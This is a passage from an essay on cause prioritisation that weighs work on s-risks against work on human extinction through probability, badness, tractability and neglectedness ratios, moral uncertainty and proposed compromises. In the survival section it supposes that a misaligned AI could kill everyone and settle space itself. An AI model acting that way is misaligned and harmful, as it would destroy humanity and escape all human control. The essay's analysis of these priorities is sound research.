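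0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) ≈ 61%.

If hundreds of capable people had studied the problem in detail, a promising field would probably have attracted more of them. Using 20% instead of 60% would then give about 83%. But 60% seems closer to the truth, since most people in AI safety have probably never spent even a month on s-risks.

Anyone who makes this adjustment should make it only once. If a researcher has already inferred from how few people have chosen to work on s-risks that they are hard to reduce, she can still apply the full diminishing-returns factor. Reducing that factor for the same reason would count the low headcount twice.

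## How the judgments divide effort between suffering and extinction

The small number of people working on s-risks counts in favour of joining them only in combination with the other judgments. The value of adding one person to s-risk work, as a multiple of the value of adding the same person to extinction work, is roughly

probability ratio × badness ratio × tractability ratio × neglectedness ratio.

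For each of the first three factors, the ratio is the figure for s-risks divided by the figure for extinction. For neglectedness, it is the number of people working on extinction divided by the number working on s-risks. If the product of these ratios is above 1, the next person does more good by working on s-risks.

### Christiano's guesses

Paul Christiano's 2017 comment supplies two of the four ratios: 1/100 for probability and perhaps 1/10 for tractability. If we treat his existential catastrophes as extinction, that gives

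1/100 × 1/10 = 1/1,000,

so an s-risk would have to be 1,000 times as bad as extinction for the two kinds of work to break even. A neglectedness factor of 20 lowers the break-even point to 50.

Applying that factor may be a mistake, though. Christiano didn't say whether he was guessing what an extra hour of work would achieve. If he was, he had already allowed for how few people worked on s-risks, and the break-even point stays at 1,000.

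The product of the four ratios applies only to the next person choosing between the fields. As people move to s-risks, the neglectedness ratio falls, and people should stop moving when the product reaches 1. If each doubling of a field solves the same share of its problem, the ideal ratio of s-risk workers to extinction workers is the product of the other three ratios. Suppose there are 1,050 people to divide between the two fields, and that Christiano's guesses for probability and tractability are right.

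| How many times as bad as extinction an s-risk is | People on s-risks | People on extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1,040 |
| 50 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 95 | 955 |
| 1,000 | 525 | 525 |
| 10,000 | 955 | 95 |

On these numbers, someone who thinks an s-risk is 50 times as bad as extinction should want 50 people working on s-risks and 1,000 on extinction, which is close to the latest headcounts. Someone who thinks it is 1,000 times as bad should want half of all these people working on s-risks. Someone who thinks it is only 10 times as bad should still want about ten, although a field that small might not be able to function.

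### A factor of 10¹²

Dawn, by contrast, puts the combined advantage of s-risk work at 10¹² before accounting for probability. If s-risks are a tenth as likely as extinction, the advantage is still 10¹¹, and nearly everyone should switch to s-risk work.

Dawn doesn't break this number down, but *Why are we so complacent about AI hell* contains some of the factors. Dawn would accept one second of extreme suffering in exchange for about ten years of extreme bliss, a ratio of roughly 1 to 300 million, and thinks a tenth as many people work on s-risks as on alignment. Multiplying 300 million by 10 gives 3 billion. To reach 10¹², s-risks would also have to be about 300 times as tractable, but Christiano thought they were a tenth as tractable.

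Dawn argues that preventing s-risks is highly tractable because it only requires avoiding a few terrible outcomes, whereas alignment requires giving an AI one of the few possible goals that resemble human values. Dawn also argues that any fairly rational AI should want to adopt a good method for avoiding destructive conflict, because conflict wastes resources. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Why are we so complacent about AI hell* agreed that AI conflict was a top priority but rejected this second argument. If every rational AI would avoid conflict, there would be little left to do. People need to work on preventing conflict only if some capable AIs would fail to avoid it and developers can influence which kind they build.

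The 300 million is also a ratio between equal amounts of time, and it becomes a badness ratio only if the s-risk contains about as much suffering as extinction would cost in happiness. Althaus and Gloor's example of an s-risk has 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future with 10³⁵ happy ones. If all the lives are equally long and intense, Dawn's own trade-off makes this s-risk

300 million × 10²⁵ / 10³⁵ = 0.03

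times as bad as losing the happy lives. Extinction would be about 30 times worse. Dawn presumably has in mind an s-risk that fills much more of the future, but that event is less likely too.

### Averaging the ratio

Christiano also objected to the way people often arrive at enormous multipliers, by averaging over their uncertainty: "There's a 50% chance that s-risks are two million times worse, so in expectation they are at least a million times worse." He said that the average of a ratio is irrelevant, and that we should compare the average badness of an s-risk with the average badness of an existential catastrophe.

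Suppose we don't know how good experiences can get, and think these two possibilities equally likely. The units are invented.

| Possibility | Loss from extinction | Badness of the s-risk | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bliss can be as intense as torment | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Bliss is always feeble | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Average | 500,000.5 | 1,000,000 | 500,000.5 |

The average of the two ratios is about 500,000, but the ratio of the two averages is about 2. The second figure shows where a unit of effort prevents more expected harm. In the case where the ratio is a million, hardly anything is at stake in extinction, so that case should have little effect on how much we care about extinction overall.

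Christiano thought there was a good chance, say more than 25%, that good experiences can be produced as efficiently as bad ones. If we replace the 50% in the example with 25%, the ratio of averages is about 4, well below the break-even point of 50. Another participant in the discussion doubted that human happiness could ever be produced as efficiently as pain, because pain requires only an inner state, while much of what people value depends on the outside world. Christiano answered that future minds might differ from ours in ways that make very good experiences much easier to create.

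His argument depends on holding the badness of torment fixed across both cases while the value of bliss varies, as his example does. If we instead hold the value of bliss at 1 and let the badness of torment be 1 or 1,000,000, the ratio of averages is about 500,000 again. We can reasonably measure both experiences on one scale when the uncertainty is factual, such as how intense bliss can get. But there is no agreed scale when the uncertainty is moral, such as how much weight torment deserves, so someone with a huge multiplier can choose a scale that preserves it.

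### What moral views do to the badness ratio

David Althaus proposed a simple rule for relating moral views to priorities, which compares two numbers. The normative ratio is how many times more important it is to prevent a unit of bad than to create a unit of good. The expected ratio is how many units of good the future will contain, on average, for each unit of bad. If the expected ratio is higher, the future is worth having and there is a case for preventing extinction. If the normative ratio is higher, preventing s-risks and improving the quality of the future look better.

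We can use the same two numbers to compare the value of removing suffering with the value of survival. For example, someone might expect 1,000 units of good for each unit of bad.

| Normative ratio | Value of survival | Value of removing all the bad | The second divided by the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 900 | 100 | 0.11 |
| 500 | 500 | 500 | 1 |
| 900 | 100 | 900 | 9 |
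| 2,000 | −1,000 | 2,000 | Survival is bad |

Raising the figure from 500 to 900 gives suffering less than twice as much weight but makes removing it nine times as important relative to survival, mostly because survival then has little net value. A very high badness ratio can therefore come from pessimism about the future as well as from a strong aversion to suffering. The table also describes removing everything bad, which no project could do. Althaus says that his rule leaves out tractability, neglectedness and cooperation.

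To find people's normative ratios, Althaus suggested asking them to imagine a world in which 100 people suffer extremely and everyone else lives in a utopia, and to say how many people the utopia would have to contain before they would create this world. An answer of 100,000 suggests a ratio of 1,000. But the same person might demand many years of flourishing in return for one minute of torture, and only an hour in return for a week of depression. Answers may also change within weeks. Even so, he thinks it is better to guess these numbers separately than to guess the whole decision at once.

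Gloor suggests that a view on which preventing extreme suffering is 100 or perhaps 1,000 times as important as creating the best possible happiness will probably favour s-risk work. At lower ratios, the choice depends more on forecasts. For people who think no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering, the ratio is infinite.

DiGiovanni gave an argument for that position in 2021. If enough happiness can outweigh any suffering, then a world of very happy people and no suffering is worse than some world with a much larger number of people who do nothing but suffer, as long as the second world also has enough people whose lives are barely worth living. Philosophers call this the very repugnant conclusion. Giving suffering 100 times as much weight doesn't avoid it, because 100 times as many barely good lives would outweigh the suffering again.

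Critics reply that nobody can imagine that much happiness, so our revulsion is weak evidence. DiGiovanni accepts that every known theory about the value of populations conflicts with something plausible, and recommends staying uncertain about which is right. He also argues that evolution would make us think life is worth its suffering whether or not it is. Christiano argues that our strong dislike of suffering also evolved, and is no better a guide to what matters.

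If the ratio is infinite, any chance, however small, of preventing the worst suffering outweighs any amount of happiness. Critics of Pascal's mugging object to this recklessness.

### Dividing effort when unsure about morality

Someone who gives each of these views some credence needs a way to combine them. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that moral uncertainty favours preventing severe suffering, because it is bad on most moral views, whereas those views differ on what is good. If so, s-risk work might be someone's best choice even if it isn't the top priority on any view they find likely.

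The division of effort depends heavily on how we combine the views. If we put them all on one scale and average, a 1% credence in a ratio of 300 million contributes 3 million to the average and overwhelms the other 99%. Another method is to imagine a parliament in which each view has seats in proportion to our credence in it, and the delegates bargain over what to do. A view with 1% of the seats might then get about 1% of the effort. Under this method, a person who is 20% confident in a suffering-focused view could reasonably give a fifth of their time or money to s-risks, whether that view's ratio was 1,000 or 300 million.

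### Is survival good on balance?

The product assumes that preventing extinction is good, an assumption Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) defend in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. They expect our descendants to have values we would mostly endorse after reflection, and the technology to act on them. They also argue that suffering-focused people have reasons to want humanity to survive, because humans could relieve suffering elsewhere in the universe, and another species might otherwise settle space and treat its victims worse than we would.

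DiGiovanni's critique takes up both reasons. For the second, let p be the probability that others settle space if we don't, and x how many times more suffering they would cause than we would. Our survival then reduces expected suffering only if

p × x > 1.

If p is 25%, the others would have to cause more than four times as much suffering as we would. Humans are the only example we have of a species that might settle space, so nobody can say much about x. On relieving suffering elsewhere, Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that future agents will spend 40 times as much on goals we would share as on opposite ones. DiGiovanni thinks we can justify a ratio of at most 10, at which the survivors would cause more suffering than they relieve. Since changing this guess by a factor of four can reverse the conclusion, we shouldn't put much confidence in either answer.

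Pilz, Bergman and colleagues also explain why preventing extinction might be bad in expectation. Gloor estimates that a future in which people settle space but end up with much less happiness is about 40 times as likely as a near-perfect one. If a near-perfect future is worth 100 units and only these two kinds of future count, survival is good on balance only if the less happy futures average better than −2.5 units.

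The cause of extinction matters too. If a pandemic or nuclear war killed everyone, people would never settle space. But Gloor expects survivors to rebuild after most large catastrophes of these kinds, and puts the chance that one would only delay space settlement at 80–93%. A misaligned AI that killed everyone would probably settle space itself, so for a suffering-focused person, preventing extinction by AI mostly changes who settles it. DiGiovanni very tentatively thinks a misaligned AI would cause slightly less suffering than humans would. Gloor thinks alignment work is roughly neutral or slightly positive for suffering-focused views by default, and strongly positive if researchers take care to avoid especially bad failures. This disagreement matters more than the general one for anyone choosing between kinds of AI work.

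None of this justifies trying to cause extinction. DiGiovanni rejects doing so for four reasons: it would discredit the effort to reduce suffering, it would betray people with other values, it might bring about catastrophes that humanity survives in a worse state, and anyone's moral views might be wrong.

Survival may also matter for reasons other than the balance of happiness and suffering. Extinction would kill everyone now alive, which most people have strong reasons to prevent. Fanciullo reports in *Why prevent human extinction?* that several philosophers also think humanity's existence has value for its own sake. Someone who shares that view could support work to prevent extinction even if they expected happiness and suffering to cancel out.

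### Leaving the choice to our descendants

William MacAskill has argued that moral uncertainty favours preventing extinction, because extinction would end humanity's chance to resolve that uncertainty and act on the answer. If humanity survives, our descendants can think about moral questions for much longer, and they can still put preventing suffering first if that turns out to be right.

The Center on Long-Term Risk replies that an s-risk would probably happen because people with ordinary values had lost control. An AI might have taken power, or groups might have settled distant stars before anyone finished reflecting, and the distance between them would make agreement hard. Gloor adds that the option is least useful in the futures where it is most likely to exist, since thoughtful and compassionate descendants would avoid most s-risks anyway.

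To see how much this matters, suppose that thoughtful people end up in control with 30% probability. Those futures contain 1 unit of suffering on average, and the others contain 100. Expected suffering is then

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 100 = 70.3 units,

and our descendants' wisdom can remove only 0.3 of it. The option has much more value for someone who thinks the future will probably be good and wants to know what to do with it. Gloor agrees that it deserves some weight, because later generations may discover something that changes the whole comparison, but not enough to settle the matter for a person who finds suffering-focused views quite plausible.

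### How long would survival last?

David Thorstad shows in *High risk, low reward* that a high probability of extinction can be a reason against making its prevention the top priority. People who think extinction is very likely often draw the opposite conclusion.

In his simplest model, each century is worth v and has the same probability r of ending in extinction. If we survive this century, the value of this century and everything after it is v/r on average. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction f raises our chance of surviving it by f × r, so the gain is

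f × r × v/r = f × v.

Halving the extinction risk is worth half a century whether the risk is 20% or 2%, because r cancels out. If the work instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, it is worth less when the risk is high. One point is worth a twentieth of a century when r is 20% and half a century when r is 2%. In both cases, surviving this century achieves little if people will probably die out in one of the next few.

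The value can be much higher if the danger is temporary. If the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% afterwards, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. If the risk stays at 20% for 20 centuries before falling, the same reduction is worth less than half a century. Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far so soon. But he doesn't consider the argument that AI could end the dangerous period, for example by putting one well-run system in charge of managing risks. Many people who work on extinction from AI believe something like this.

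Thorstad's result strengthens the case for working on s-risks only if the terrible future is more stable than the good one. If every kind of civilization is equally likely to die out, a terrible future will also be short, and the ratio of its badness to that of extinction stays the same. At 20% extinction risk per century, a free civilization that survives this century lasts five centuries on average. A locked-in dictatorship that lasted 1,000 centuries, each as bad as a free century is good, would be 200 times as bad as losing the free civilization. Anyone who accepts this argument has to explain why a dictator could make the world safe from extinction when free people couldn't.

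### What follows from each objection

The table starts from Christiano's guesses with the neglectedness factor of 20, so that the break-even point is 50.

| If you accept that… | The comparison changes because… | And you have reason to favour… |
|---|---|---|
| S-risks are ten times less likely than Christiano guessed | The break-even point rises to 500 | Extinction work, unless you weigh suffering very heavily |
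| Very small probabilities don't count | The worst and narrowest s-risks drop out, and the milder ones have a lower badness ratio | Broad work on norms and institutions, or extinction work |
| The evidence supports only a range of probabilities | The product may be above 1 at one end and below 1 at the other | Either choice, or research that could narrow the range |
| Nobody knows what would reduce s-risks | The tractability ratio is close to zero, or its sign is unclear | Research first, or work with clearer effects |
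| Much related work already reduces s-risks | The neglectedness factor falls to about 4 and the break-even point rises to 250 | Only those s-risk projects that others are missing |
| Survival isn't good on balance | The value of extinction work is zero or negative, so dividing by it makes no sense | S-risk work, or reducing suffering now |
| A high risk of extinction will continue | The long-term benefits of both kinds of work shrink, unless an s-risk would be locked in | Present problems |

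The objections' effects on the break-even point multiply, so someone who accepts both the first and the fifth has a break-even point of 2,500. Someone who rejects all seven may still prefer extinction work because they think an s-risk is less than 50 times as bad as extinction.

### When s-risks look intractable

A suffering-focused person who accepts the fourth objection need not conclude that they should work on extinction instead. Low tractability makes s-risk work less valuable, but it doesn't make survival any more valuable, and for this person survival may be worth little or nothing. They should compare s-risk work with other ways to reduce suffering.

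Research is one alternative. Christiano thought that understanding s-risks and looking for new interventions was worth some investment even for people with ordinary views about happiness and suffering. Say that a year of extinction work by one person is worth 1 unit, and that no known s-risk project is worth as much. Ten people spend a year looking for a better one, which costs 10 units of extinction work. They have a 5% chance of finding a project worth 3 units per person per year, on which others will then spend 200 years of work in total. The expected gain is

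0.05 × 200 × (3 − 1) = 20 units,

twice the cost. The search would be worthwhile at any chance of success above 2.5%. These figures are invented, and the conclusion depends on people actually moving when the research succeeds. It also gets weaker over time, because each year of searching that finds nothing should lower the estimate of the chance of success.

Another option is to build capacity by training researchers, keeping some money in reserve, and watching for a change that makes s-risks easier to reduce. 80,000 Hours says that current work is mostly research and encouraging others to join, and that people should understand the area well before they try anything more ambitious. Gloor thinks it may be too early to design safeguards for AI systems whose workings nobody knows yet. But the added researchers and money will reduce s-risks only if someone eventually finds an effective way to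 use them.

The person could also reduce suffering that exists today, for example on factory farms. This suffering is much smaller in scale than an s-risk, but they can see whether their work succeeds. If a campaign reliably prevents 1,000 units of suffering and an s-risk project has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing 100 billion, the campaign prevents ten times as much in expectation.

### Compromises

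Christiano proposed that everyone concerned with the long-term future think a little about s-risks and take the easiest opportunities to reduce them, while suffering-focused people take fewer actions that tend to lead to the destruction of the world. He would also like to avoid giving people who want more s-risk research an incentive to spread suffering-focused views. They have that incentive if only suffering-focused people do the research, and it is weaker if others do some of it.

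Both sides can gain by their own standards if they trade effort. Suppose an alignment team spends some of its time checking its methods for near misses. The team loses 5 units of value by its own standards, and suffering-focused people value the result at 40. In return, the suffering-focused people spend time worth 5 units to them on a security review that the alignment team values at 40. Each side is 35 units better off. Such a bargain is hard to enforce, so it probably works best with projects that each side would find fairly easy to justify anyway.

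In 2023 Gloor proposed dividing the work by comparative advantage. He argues that the people who first took up s-risks mostly lacked the technical skills that the most promising projects need. Alignment researchers know more about how AI systems work and how companies train them, so they may be the first to notice when an s-risk becomes preventable. He mainly wants those who like big-picture thinking to look out for opportunities, and doesn't ask all alignment researchers to switch to s-risk work.

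However, being better at s-risk work isn't enough to give someone a comparative advantage in it. Suppose that in a year an alignment researcher could produce either 10 units of alignment work or 6 of s-risk work, and an s-risk researcher could produce either 2 or 4. The alignment researcher is better at both, but she gives up about 1.7 units of alignment work for each unit of s-risk work, while the s-risk researcher gives up only half a unit. So they should both stay in their own fields. Gloor's proposal makes most sense for tasks that take an alignment researcher very little time, such as spotting a dangerous training method in a project she already understands.

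Cooperation also affects which solutions people should look for. If 1% of the beings in an otherwise wonderful future would live in misery, people with nearly any moral view would favour helping the 1% without changing the rest of the future. Only a few would approve of preventing the whole future to prevent the misery. Gloor recommends that suffering-focused people choose solutions that help the 1%, and never raise the risk of extinction. He recommends that everyone else give some weight to avoiding the worst failures of AI.

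He also suggests that people could agree to support whatever they would value after long reflection, with each view weighted by how likely people are to reach it. Nobody would then gain by winning others over early. But people would need a fair idea of where reflection leads, which nobody has measured.

Much of the work that Gloor recommends for suffering-focused people also helps prevent extinction. It includes keeping AI systems open to correction, avoiding races between developers, and not trying to give early systems a complete set of human values. He expects people focused on suffering and people focused on extinction to agree on most of this as long as they have time, and to disagree more if they come to believe that powerful AI is close.
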